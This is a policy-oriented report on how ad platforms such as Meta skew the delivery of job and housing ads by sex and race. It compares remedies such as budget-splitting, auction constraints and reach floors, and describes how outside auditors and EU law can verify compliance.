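Splitting a budget by race or sex requires someone to assign each user to a group and use that label to decide which group's share pays for the ad. Platforms often reject separate campaigns for each group, because an employer could fund only the one for men.

The platform could avoid that danger by running a single ad open to everyone and splitting the budget itself. Imana and colleagues note that Meta already has tools that divide an advertiser's budget automatically, and that the company could infer race as it does for VRS.

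However, the platform would still be treating people differently by race or sex, so it could face a claim of disparate treatment. In the cost example, a man could object that the platform moved $3.33 from men to women because of their sex. American courts have not settled how far a company may use protected traits to prevent a disparate impact. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that threw out a promotion exam because of its results by race. The Court held that before taking such a step, an employer needs strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

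VRS is easier to defend on this point because the model that changes the bids does not receive a user's sex or race. But Baumann, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Online Ad Delivery*, point out that if VRS works, it has the same effect as using those traits directly. The legal advantage of VRS therefore depends on its method, so a court that looked only at results might treat both systems alike.

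### Limits inside the auction

A platform could also make balance a condition of the auction. Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2019), in *Toward Controlling Discrimination in Online Ad Auctions*, set a lower and an upper limit on each group's share of an ad's audience:

lower limit ≤ impressions shown to the group / all impressions of the ad ≤ upper limit

For example, the platform might require women to receive between 45% and 55% of a job ad's impressions, but set no limits for a maternity clothes ad. Celis and colleagues ask which auction earns the platform the most money within the limits. They prove that, under standard assumptions about bids, the platform only has to move each ad's score up or down by a fixed amount for each group and let the highest score win.

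In the competition example, the bus company's job ad scores 0.17 among women and loses to a rival ad that scores 0.20. Adding 0.04 to the job ad's score for women would raise it to 0.21, enough to win. The addition is the same for every woman, so the ad still goes first to the women with the highest scores, and the platform can still use individual interest within each group.

The team tested the method on about 20 million bids for search ads on Yahoo from 2002 and 2003. The data did not identify users, so the team treated each pair of related search terms as two groups of people. They chose 3,282 pairs for which the ordinary auction was clearly unbalanced, then required each advertiser to win equally often on both terms. The platform lost less than 5% of its revenue, and less than 5% of the wins moved from one advertiser to another.

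Those figures are encouraging, but they are weak evidence of how much Meta would lose today. The bids are more than twenty years old, and ad prices may vary more or less between search terms than between men and women. The limits also apply only to each group's share of an ad's audience, so an ad could meet them by reaching fewer people in one group rather than more in the other.

### Changing one advertiser's bids

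Nasr and Tschantz leave the auction unchanged and change how a single advertiser bids. Under their stricter rule, called K-parity, the numbers of impressions shown to men and to women may never differ by more than K.

In their example, an advertiser values every impression at 20, while the highest rival bid is 5 for a man and 21 for a woman. The winner pays the second-highest bid. Suppose K is 1 and the next three users are a woman, then two men.

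| Strategy | Gain from the woman | Gain from the first man | Gain from the second man | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, always bid 20 | 0 (loses) | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| K-parity, always bid 20 | 0 (loses) | 15 | 0 (cannot bid) | 15 |
| K-parity, bid 22 for the woman | −1 | 15 | 15 | 29 |

An advertiser that keeps bidding 20 loses half its gain, because it can't show the ad to a second man until it has reached a woman. If it overpays slightly for the woman, it loses only 1 out of 30. Nasr and Tschantz work out the best bid when the advertiser does not know who will come next.

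They also offer a looser rule, modelled on the "four-fifths" guideline that US regulators use for hiring. The advertiser's success rate in auctions for women must be at least a set fraction, such as 80%, of its success rate for men, and vice versa. A small allowance keeps the first few impressions from breaking the rule.

In simulations, the platform's revenue usually stayed the same or rose, and in the worst case it fell to 99.3% of normal. The advertiser pays because it sometimes has to bid more than an impression is worth to it. The cost is highest when women are scarce. Rivals then win most of the auctions for women, and the advertiser has to stop showing the ad to men while it waits to reach more women, which does not benefit women.

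To follow either rule, an advertiser must know a user's sex before bidding. Some ad exchanges provide enough data to infer it, but on Facebook the bus company never sees the individual auctions, so Meta would have to run the strategy for the company.

### How fair advertisers can produce an unfair system

Rules that apply to one advertiser at a time can fail when ads compete. In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) prove that two advertisers can each treat similar people alike and together still produce unfair results, whatever rule the platform uses to choose between them.

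In this invented example, Ana and Ben are equally qualified to drive a bus, and the bus company bids for each of them 50% of the time. A shop selling household goods bids for Ana 80% of the time and for Ben 20% of the time, because Ana is much more likely to buy something. If both advertisers bid, the shop wins.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the bus company bids | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the shop bids | 80% | 20% |
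| Chance of seeing the job ad when the shop wins ties | 10% | 40% |
| Chance of seeing the job ad with a lottery first | 25% | 25% |

Ana sees the job ad only if the shop does not bid and the bus company does, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. For Ben, the probability is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. An inspector who examined only the bus company would find that it treated both people identically, and the shop has a reasonable explanation for preferring Ana.

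The last row shows Dwork and Ilvento's proposed remedy. Before looking at any bids, the platform holds a lottery to decide which kind of ad may use the slot. If each kind has an even chance, Ana and Ben both see the job ad 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, of the time. The platform doesn't need to know anyone's sex or race, but it shows fewer ads. In this example it fills half of its slots, down from three-quarters, and the shop loses half its impressions.

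When each category of ad has many advertisers, the platform needs a second step. *Multi-Category Fairness in Sponsored Search Auctions* (2019) proposes that the platform first divide the chance of winning among categories such as jobs and credit, then divide each category's portion among its advertisers.

Balancing only the totals for men and women can also leave out a group that advertisers compete for intensely. Dwork and Ilvento give the example of new mothers, whom shops especially want to reach. Suppose 40 out of 100 eligible women are new mothers, and a job ad has reached 30 out of 100 men. The employer raises its bids for women until the ad has reached 30 of them too, but all 30 are among the 60 women who are not new mothers. The audience is balanced by sex, but no new mother has seen the ad. VRS, limits on shares and splitting budgets by sex could all miss this, and the platform may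 not have data on who is a parent.

### Switching off response prediction

A platform could stop predicting how users will respond to housing, job, credit and education ads, instead of correcting the effects of those predictions. It would give every eligible user the same estimated action rate for a particular ad, so the ad's score would no longer depend on the user.

This would solve the problem in the bus company's prediction example. If the platform used a rate of 1.5% for everyone, the ad would score 0.17 for both men and women and beat the rival's 0.15.

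It would do nothing in the competition example, where the estimated rate was already the same for everyone and the job ad lost auctions only because a rival bid more to reach women. The platform would also still predict who will click on shoe ads, so a shoe ad with a high predicted click rate among women can push the job ad out of their feeds.

An advertiser can't switch off prediction by choosing the reach objective, since most of the Facebook runs in the 2021 job-ad study still had skewed delivery under that setting. The platform would also have to remove personal predictions from the quality score, its automatic bids and the earlier ranking stages that decide which ads enter the auction.

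The main advantage is that the platform needs no data on race or sex and does not have to treat anyone differently because of them. The main drawback is that people see less relevant ads. In the earlier invented example, showing the ad at random brought only about a quarter of the clicks. If the bus company pays for each click, the platform earns less from each slot. If it pays for each impression, the company gets fewer clicks for its money. The loss would be smaller for an ad that interests most people, and larger for an ad for a specialised job that suits one person in a thousand.

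### Minimum reach

A rule that requires only equal shares can be met by an ad that hardly anyone sees. In *Implementing Fairness Constraints in Markets Using Taxes and Subsidies* (2022), Peysakhovich, Kroer and Usunier, who all worked at Meta, show how this could happen. Suppose an employer values an impression at 1.5 for one group and 0.4 for the other. If it has to buy equal numbers of each, an average impression is worth 0.95 to it, so it loses money when impressions cost 1 each. In their example, every job advertiser leaves the market for this reason. Neither group then sees any job ads, which satisfies the rule, and other advertisers buy the slots for less.

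They constructed this market to show what can go wrong, so it doesn't tell us how often employers would leave a real one. But it does show why a limit on skew should come with a floor, meaning a minimum amount of exposure. A floor can take two forms:

- **For each ad.** The ad must reach at least as many people as it would have without the fairness rule. The platform has to estimate what would have happened, perhaps by running a small share of ads without the rule.
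- **For a whole category.** Job ads together must receive at least a set number of impressions among women, for example. Peysakhovich and colleagues show that a platform can achieve this with one discount for all job ads shown to women. It can raise the discount while exposure is below the floor and lower it when exposure is above.

A category floor does not ensure balance within the category, because the platform could meet a floor for women entirely with ads for cashier jobs while showing all the ads for engineering jobs to men. A discount can hurt some of the advertisers that receive it, because rivals who lose the discounted slots may bid more for other slots that those advertisers want. A floor, like a limit on variance, should count people instead of impressions.

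### Making the platform pay

When a fairness rule moves an ad towards people who cost more to reach, someone has to pay the extra cost. If the advertiser's budget stays fixed, the ad reaches fewer people. Simulations by Baumann and colleagues suggest that levelling down is then likely unless the platform bears the cost.

In the competition example, Meta could raise the bus company's score among women from 0.17 to 0.21 without charging it for the increase. The job ad would then win the slot, and Meta would give up the rival ad, whose total value was 0.03 higher before the change. The bus company's budget would go as far as before. Imana and colleagues suggest a similar change to how Meta calculates total value or sets prices for these ads.

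The platform might not lose much revenue. *Is Fair Advertising Good for Platforms?* uses a theoretical model in which advertisers adjust their spending in response to the rules. Requiring an employer to bid equally for every group can weaken competition and sometimes makes the disparity worse. This requirement may work better if the platform also raises the employer's bid or budget until exposure is equal. That can increase the platform's revenue, because other advertisers then have to bid more to win.

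The cost also depends on the fairness rule. Baumann and colleagues found that matching each group's share of the audience to its share of eligible users generally cost platforms more than equality of opportunity, which requires that, among people who would click on an ad, the same proportion of each group sees it. Equality of opportunity costs less because it lets delivery reflect real differences in interest between groups. But in practice a platform has to guess who would click, and if it underestimates women's interest, it can appear to meet the rule while showing the ad to too few women.

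A platform told to absorb the cost could recover it by raising the prices of all job ads. A regulator would therefore have to examine prices across the whole category as well as the charge for each correction.

### Letting users decide

Imana and colleagues also suggest letting users switch off relevance optimisation for high-stakes ads while keeping it for others, such as ads for shoes and films. If a woman did this, the platform's predictions about what she would click on would no longer stop her seeing ads for bus-driver jobs, but she could still miss them if shops outbid the bus company.

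*Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality* describes a system in which users pick the categories of ads they want, such as jobs or credit, and the platform guarantees fair treatment within each one. The platform asks users because competition differs so much between people that enforcing fairness in every category at once can leave everyone worse off.

A stated choice is better evidence of interest than a click, and it doesn't require data on race or sex. But many people never change their settings, and those who do may already be looking for work, so the default would matter more than the option. If relevance optimisation were off for job ads until a user switched it on, it would protect even people who didn't know the setting existed.

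### Choosing between them

| Option | What it guarantees | Needs users' sex or race? | Who pays first | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget-splitting | Money set aside for each group | Yes | Advertiser | Groups cost different amounts, or the platform sorts people wrongly |
| Limits in the auction | Each group's share stays within bounds | Yes | Platform | Total exposure falls, or a subgroup such as mothers misses out |
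| Constrained bidding | Similar numbers or success rates for each group | Yes | Advertiser | The ad stalls when one group is scarce |
| Lottery between kinds of ad | Shops can't crowd out job ads for some users | No | Platform and other advertisers | Slots go unfilled |
| No response prediction | No skew from predicted response to the ad | No | Advertiser or platform, depending on what the advertiser pays for | Competition still causes skew |
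| Reach floor | A minimum amount of exposure | Only if set by group | Whoever funds the discount | The platform meets it with worse offers |
| Platform pays | The advertiser's budget goes as far as before | Depends on the rule it supports | Platform | The platform raises prices elsewhere |
| User control | A choice for those who use it | No | Platform and advertisers | Few people change the default |

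Budget-splitting has the best practical evidence, because two teams have tried it with real ads. It suits a platform that knows users' sex or race fairly accurately and operates where the law clearly lets it use that information. Limits in the auction make more sense when a regulator wants a specific range for each ad and the platform can adjust scores continuously. Constrained bidding is mainly for advertisers on exchanges that let them bid on each user separately.

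Where the law or poor data rules out sorting people into groups, a platform could combine a lottery with switching off response prediction. In the bus company's examples, the lottery would deal with competition from shops, and switching off prediction would deal with guesses about who will click on a job ad. Ads would be considerably less relevant, however, and many slots would go unsold. These drawbacks are easier to justify for jobs and housing open to almost anyone than for highly specialised work.

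A reach floor and a requirement that the platform pay are worth adding to any rule on shares, especially when one group costs much more to reach. User control can also be combined with any of the other measures, but it is a weak remedy alone, because a woman who doesn't know she is missing bus-driver ads has no reason to look for the setting.

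## Verifying compliance: what outside auditors can see and what they need

If Meta adjusts the bus company's bids or splits its budget to balance the audience, the company sees only a campaign report at the end. It can't tell whether the remedy worked on its own ad or on other advertisers' ads. The 2022 settlement made an outside reviewer responsible for checking this for housing ads.

### What Meta's reviewer checked

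Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and paid for its work, with the Justice Department's consent. Imana and colleagues explain in their 2025 evaluation that every four months Meta sent the firm a file covering each housing ad with at least 300 impressions. For each ad, the file contained the ad's impressions by group, the past month's impressions among eligible users by group, and the variance Meta had calculated.

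Guidehouse recalculated variance and coverage from these counts. The coverage figures in its October 2024 report matched Meta's to a tenth of a percentage point on all eight measures. This shows that Meta did the arithmetic correctly, but if Meta had miscounted the women who saw an ad, Guidehouse would have repeated the mistake.

Guidehouse had no data on individual users, so it created an artificial dataset representing ten days of housing ads and used it to test how Meta sampled users, estimated race and added up impressions. While following up these tests, Meta discovered that its software, which was supposed to sample about 6,000 eligible users for each ad, sometimes returned far fewer. It replaced the software in January 2024. Guidehouse also found that Meta had left out some housing ads that advertisers had placed in a second category, such as credit. When Guidehouse added them back,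 Meta still met every target.

Some of the reviewer's standards were generous. Guidehouse treated a sample of 385 users as large enough because it gives a margin of error of 5 percentage points, but that is as large as the 5% variance limit. A full sample of 6,000 has a margin of only about 1.3 points. If women account for 50% of eligible impressions but a small sample puts them at 45%, an ad that gives women 45% of its impressions will appear to have no variance, when the true figure is 5%. Such errors probably didn't help Meta overall, because most ads were under the limit and random errors would push more of them over it than under it.

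A review like this can catch faulty arithmetic, missing ads and missed targets. It cannot reliably catch false counts, because Guidehouse had no access to Meta's internal systems and ran no test ads. Guidehouse also received no cost data, so it could not have noticed that VRS made ads more expensive. The file counted impressions rather than people, so Guidehouse could not tell whether an ad reached many people or the same few repeatedly.

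Guidehouse had each ad's impressions, so it could have checked whether Meta was neglecting the largest campaigns. Imana and colleagues recommend that a reviewer make this check, but the settlement required Guidehouse only to verify the agreed coverage figures.

The reviewer also accepted Meta's 50% cut-off for estimating race as standard practice, although its own tests showed that the cut-off affected the results. VRS could in theory balance the groups that BISG labels Black and white while leaving a skew between people who actually are Black and white. The 2025 outside experiments, which used test ads costing $20 each, provided reassuring evidence that the official reviews lacked. They relied on the race recorded in voter records and still found that VRS greatly reduced the variance.

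### Criticism from AlgorithmWatch

In *Don't count on Meta's new AI system to solve discriminatory ads*, Albert argues that gaps in the first review, published in June 2023, make its conclusions hard to verify. Imana and colleagues credit this criticism to AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit where Albert used to work. Daniel Kahn Gillmor, a technologist at the ACLU, told Albert that the review did not show how many ads had far more than 1,000 impressions, or how many users' sex or race Meta did not know. Gillmor said a good auditor should at least report how much it cannot see.

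Guidehouse's 2024 reports partly answer this. They explain why Meta's calculations leave out some impressions, such as those where Meta does not know the user's sex or location, and conclude that the omissions were too small to affect the result.

Albert argues that "adversarial" audits by people whom no platform pays are still needed alongside official reviews. AlgorithmWatch had run such a test in Germany, where Facebook showed an ad for truck drivers to 4,864 men and 386 women. The skew is large, but its cause can't be identified without a paired ad for comparison.

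### Levels of access

What an auditor can establish depends on what they can see.

| Access | Questions it can help answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public ad library | What did the advertiser choose? Which ads look skewed enough to test? | The cause of a skew, and usually race |
| Test ads bought by outsiders | Does the platform cause a skew? Do similar offers reach different groups? Does a remedy still work? | How the platform treats real campaigns, especially large ones |
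| Aggregate delivery data by group | Do real ads stay within a limit? Did a remedy reduce the number of people reached? | The cause of a skew, and whether the counts are true |
| Protected queries to relevance scores | Does the platform predict different responses from equally qualified men and women? | The effect of rival bids and budgets |
| Inspection or experiments inside the platform | Does the model use sex or a proxy? Does personal interest explain the skew? Would another remedy work better? | Whether the platform has shown the auditor everything |

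None of these levels settles whether the platform has a legal duty, but each can supply evidence for a claim.

Auditors can run test ads without special permission from the platform, so these ads are the best way to check what it says about its ad delivery. But they take a lot of work, and reliable methods developed slowly. Eight years passed between Sweeney's 2013 study of Google ads and the 2021 study that controlled for job qualifications.

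Aggregate data would be much more useful if they included the number of people reached and the amount spent. An auditor could then see whether a remedy was narrowing the gap between groups only by showing ads to fewer people in the better-served group, and whether it was costing small landlords more than large ones.

Only the platform can run some tests, such as showing an ad to a random sample of eligible people or comparing real housing ads with VRS on and off. In a US lawsuit, a claimant may obtain internal records through discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. But courts often keep these records confidential, so other auditors may learn little from them.

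### How a platform-supported audit works

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2022), in *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too*, propose giving vetted auditors limited access to relevance scores. A relevance score predicts how likely a user is to engage with a post or an ad. In Meta's ad auction, it is the estimated action rate. For the bus-driver ad, the audit would have four steps:

1. The auditor submits the ad and two lists of volunteers, one of women and one of men. All of them have told the auditor that they hold a bus licence.
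2. The platform calculates a score for each person, keeping temporary factors such as the time of day the same for everyone.
3. It counts how many people on each list received each score, adds random noise to the counts and returns them.
4. The auditor compares the scores of the two groups.

The auditor never sees the model's code, training data or internal settings, which protects the platform's trade secrets. The noise protects users, because a high score for an ad about disability support, for instance, might suggest that someone is disabled or cares for a disabled person.

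The noise has to meet a standard called differential privacy:

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S]

D₁ and D₂ are two lists that differ by one person, M is the process that produces the noisy counts, and S is any set of possible results. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. If ε is 0.2, adding or removing one woman can make any result at most about 22% more likely, so the auditor can learn very little about her from the result.

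To meet this standard, the platform adds noise to each count from a Laplace distribution, which makes small changes more likely than large ones. With ε at 0.2, the noise changes a count by five on average. If 300 of 1,879 women received a certain score, the platform might report 294 or 307. The share would change from 16.0% to 15.6% or 16.3%, which matters little to the audit.

The paper uses a test based on equality of opportunity. Among qualified people, the share receiving each score should be about the same for women and men:

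largest gap = max |share of women with score y − share of men with score y| ≤ α

Here α is the largest gap the auditor will accept. Imana and colleagues work out how many qualified people the auditor needs in each group:

without noise: n ≥ (2/α²) × ln(2GY/δ)

with noise: n ≥ (8/α²) × ln(3GY/δ)

G is the number of groups, Y is the number of possible scores, and δ is the accepted chance of error. For two groups, 100 scores, a 20-point gap and a 5% chance of error, the auditor needs 450 people in each group without noise and 1,879 with it, about four times as many. The paper proves that the increase is never more than 6.34 times, provided ε is greater than half of α.

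This is a modest burden to accept for privacy, but a 20-point gap is a loose standard. Tightening it to 5 points would require about 30,000 people in each group with noise, and 7,200 even without it.

Comparing one score at a time can also miss an extreme skew. Suppose women are spread evenly over scores from 1 to 50 and men over scores from 51 to 100. Each score contains 2% of one group and none of the other, so the largest gap is only 2 percentage points, even though every man scores higher than every woman. The paper's version for continuous scores avoids this by comparing the share of each group above a cut-off. At a cut-off of 50, the gap is 100 points. An auditor should use that version and recalculate the sample size, since adding up noisy counts also adds up their noise.

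The scores must also be precise enough to distinguish a win from a loss. In the bus company's auction, a predicted click rate of 1.4% wins and 1.2% loses, but both would round to 1%.

Even an accurate test of the scores does not show whether delivery is skewed. Equal scores can still produce a skewed audience if shops bid more to reach women. VRS changes bids rather than scores, so an ad could fail this test even if VRS had balanced its audience. An auditor should therefore also ask for the total values used in real auctions, after all adjustments.

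Each query reveals a little more about the people on the lists, so the platform has to divide a fixed limit on privacy loss among an auditor's queries. *P2NIA* (2025) proposes that the platform instead release one protected dataset, which the auditor can analyse repeatedly without weakening anyone's privacy further. That would avoid arguments over the number of queries, but the auditor would have to trust the platform even more, because the platform would create the dataset from its own records.

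### Are the returned scores the real ones?

The query system works only if the platform returns the scores it uses in delivery. Imana and colleagues assume that it will, partly because lying to an official auditor could have serious legal consequences. They cite the penalties Volkswagen faced for breaking emissions rules. But the same case shows that a company can deceive official testers for years. Volkswagen's cars detected the tests and ran more cleanly during them, and the deception continued until researchers measured emissions on the road.

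A platform could recognise an audit because it would know which queries came from the auditor. Auditors can use paired test ads to check whether the scores the platform returns match how it actually delivers ads. If the scores for men and women are nearly identical but the test ads show a large gap in delivery, the platform should have to explain the difference.

An auditor could also pick past auctions at random and ask the platform to reproduce the scores recorded at the time. To make later changes detectable, the platform could give a regulator a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's records. This would not prove that the original records were complete, but the platform would have to plan ahead to falsify them.

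Platforms can also give auditors wrong data by mistake. Facebook gave researchers in the Social Science One programme a dataset that left out about half of its American users. An outside researcher found the error by comparing the dataset with a report Facebook had published. Auditors therefore need at least two sources of data that they can check against each other.

### What EU law gives an auditor

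Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act require platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess "systemic risks" at least once a year, including risks to non-discrimination, and to take reasonable measures against them. The assessment must consider their advertising systems. But neither article limits skew or specifies how to measure it, so a platform can discuss discrimination at length without reporting how many women saw the job ads it delivered.

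Article 37 requires the platform to pay for a yearly independent audit. The auditor has a right of access to relevant data and premises, which is much more than Guidehouse had. The platform cannot make the auditor's fee depend on the result and must change auditors after ten years, but it still chooses the auditor. Albert warns that platforms may also set the standards by which auditors judge them, which could lead to "audit-washing". A regulator could reduce that risk by specifying tests for job and housing ads in advance.

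#### Do ad repositories show delivery by sex?

Article 39 requires a public, searchable archive of ads that identifies the advertiser, gives the main targeting criteria and reports the total number of people reached. If an ad targets particular groups, the archive must also give totals for those groups by country. The article does not clearly require separate figures for men and women if an ad is open to both.

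For ads shown in the EU, Meta's Ad Library breaks down the number of people reached by country, age band and gender. An auditor could find a company's job ads for bus drivers and office staff from the same week and compare the share of women in each audience. This comparison would use real ads and count people instead of impressions.

It would still be a weaker test than paired ads, because the library does not show whether the two ads had the same budget, bid and objective. It also doesn't report race, and some of what it does report is unreliable. Indicator's *Meta ran 4,000 more ads for AI nudifiers* found that companies advertising apps that create fake nude images had used names such as "ddd" and "111" to hide their identity. An auditor relying on such names could not group a company's ads correctly.

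#### Have researchers obtained delivery data?

Article 40 gives researchers two kinds of access. The first covers public data, such as likes and comments, which don't reveal who saw a job ad. Researchers have had difficulty getting even this data. The European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had not given researchers adequate access, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Democracy Reporting International (2025) wrote that information about LinkedIn's tool for researchers remained "extremely limited".

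The second covers internal data, which could include delivery by group. The Commission adopted the detailed rules on 2 July 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission details procedures for researchers to access data from major platforms*. The rules' introductory text mentions data on ad targeting, advertising prices and the results of platforms' own experiments, so an auditor could ask for the costs that Guidehouse never received.

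Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and show that they can keep the data secure. They must also need the data to study a systemic risk in the EU, as *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* explains. Skewed delivery of job ads should qualify, since Article 34 of the Act covers discrimination. A researcher can apply through their own country's regulator, but the regulator where the platform is based decides, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?*. For Meta, that is Ireland's media regulator.

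One early application shows how demanding the process is. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) describes a team's request for TikTok data, filed on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. Two of the team's members had already taken part in an earlier pilot. The Irish regulator rejected the request in February 2026, finding fault on five of seven points, including the team's evidence of its independence and data security.

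Researchers had filed almost 50 requests for internal data by 20 May 2026, but none had yet obtained access, according to a Commission official cited in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026). The Commission and national regulators had met the platforms on 19 May to help launch the first requests, according to *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (European Commission, 2026). Some researchers may have received data since then, but an approved request will help auditors check for discrimination in ad delivery only if it covers delivery data.

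### American proposals and the risks to researchers

The closest American proposal is the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. Senators published a draft in December 2021 and introduced a bill a year later. It would have required platforms with at least 25 million monthly users to give data to researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had approved. Senators reintroduced it in 2023, but that bill lapsed when the congressional term ended in January 2025. The Social Media DATA Act, a 2021 House bill that would have given researchers detailed advertising records, also failed to pass.

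American researchers have no right of access, so they mostly depend on tools that a platform can withdraw. Imana and colleagues report that Facebook has blocked accounts used for audits, changed its software in ways that broke auditing tools, and threatened legal action against researchers who collected data automatically. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying ads with volunteers' help.

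Auditors face less risk of prosecution than they once did. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court held that researchers who planned to test job sites for discrimination with fake profiles would not violate the main American law against computer hacking by breaking the sites' terms of service. A platform can still close an auditor's account or sue for breach of contract, and even an unsuccessful lawsuit can be expensive to defend.

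Buying test ads is safer than collecting data automatically, because the auditor uses the platform as an ordinary advertiser would. But uploading voter records involves people who have not agreed to take part. An auditor should check the platform's terms on uploaded lists, get an ethics review and avoid ads that could mislead people.

Albert warns that even researchers with official access to data in the EU may face lawsuits over findings a platform dislikes. A right to data should therefore include legal protection for those who use it responsibly.

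### Objections to outside access

Privacy justifies withholding individual records, but it is a weak reason to withhold all delivery data. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* recommends replacing improvised privacy measures with differential privacy, which adds noise whose effect on the results auditors can calculate. In that study, a large share of impressions were unusable because LinkedIn had withheld their locations.

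Noise added to the counts can still distort an audit. If it would push a group's count below zero, Meta reports zero, which can reduce the measured variance of ads with few impressions and make coverage look better. Guidehouse found this practice reasonable and concluded that it did not undermine its verification, but the platform should still publish how much noise it adds and how it handles negative counts so that others can judge the effect.

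Protecting trade secrets is a stronger reason to withhold source code than to withhold group totals. A competitor could learn something by requesting thousands of scores, but a query limit and a ban on commercial use would make this difficult. Limiting access to vetted auditors would also make it harder for advertisers to use the scores to manipulate the auction.

Recruitment is a more serious problem, because the example sample requires 1,879 women with bus licences and few auditors could recruit that many. The platform could draw a random sample from users who have agreed to take part, or the auditor could test ads for jobs that need no licence. A large platform would have to pay to build a query system, but the cost seems reasonable given how many job and housing ads it sells. A small platform could provide aggregate counts instead.

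Detecting racial skew also requires someone to hold or infer data on race. Meta does not store users' race, and Imana and colleagues showed that errors in its estimates can hide a real skew. In a platform-supported audit, volunteers could tell the auditor their race, so the platform would not need to collect it. But the auditor uploads each group as a separate list, and the platform might guess what the people on a list have in common. The law should therefore forbid the platform from keeping or reusing the lists. In Europe, volunteers may be the only practical source of data on race, because BISG relies on American census data and many European countries don't collect comparable figures.

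### A minimum specification for a credible audit

A regulator that can't get everything below should first insist on counts of people reached and independent test ads, because each can expose errors in the other.

1. **An independent auditor.** A regulator or court chooses the auditor and sets the fee, even if the platform pays it. The auditor can publish criticism without the platform's approval.
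2. **A complete list of ads.** The audit covers all job, housing, credit and education ads, including those placed in several categories. The auditor also searches for ads that advertisers failed to label.
3. **Counts of people as well as impressions.** For each ad, the platform reports eligible people, people reached, impressions and spending. It breaks these down by sex, estimated race and combinations of the two, and says how many people it could not classify.
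4. **Separate results by campaign size.** A platform cannot meet its target by balancing small ads and neglecting large ones.
5. **Unannounced test ads.** The auditor runs paired ads from accounts the platform does not know about, repeats them with new audiences and includes some larger budgets.
6. **Checks on the scores.** The auditor can query relevance scores, compare them with records of real auctions and see how the platform adjusted the bids.
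7. **Experiments inside the platform.** The platform shows some ads to random samples of eligible people to measure interest. It also runs a small, temporary comparison with its remedy switched off, to find out whether the remedy reduces reach or raises costs.
8. **Stated margins of error.** The auditor checks race estimates against what volunteers report about themselves, and includes errors from sampling and privacy noise in the results.
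9. **Regular publication.** The auditor publishes the method, results and missing data on a fixed schedule for as long as the duty lasts. In December 2023, Austin's announcement for Meta promised to post its reviewer's reports "on an ongoing basis", but that was the page's last update.
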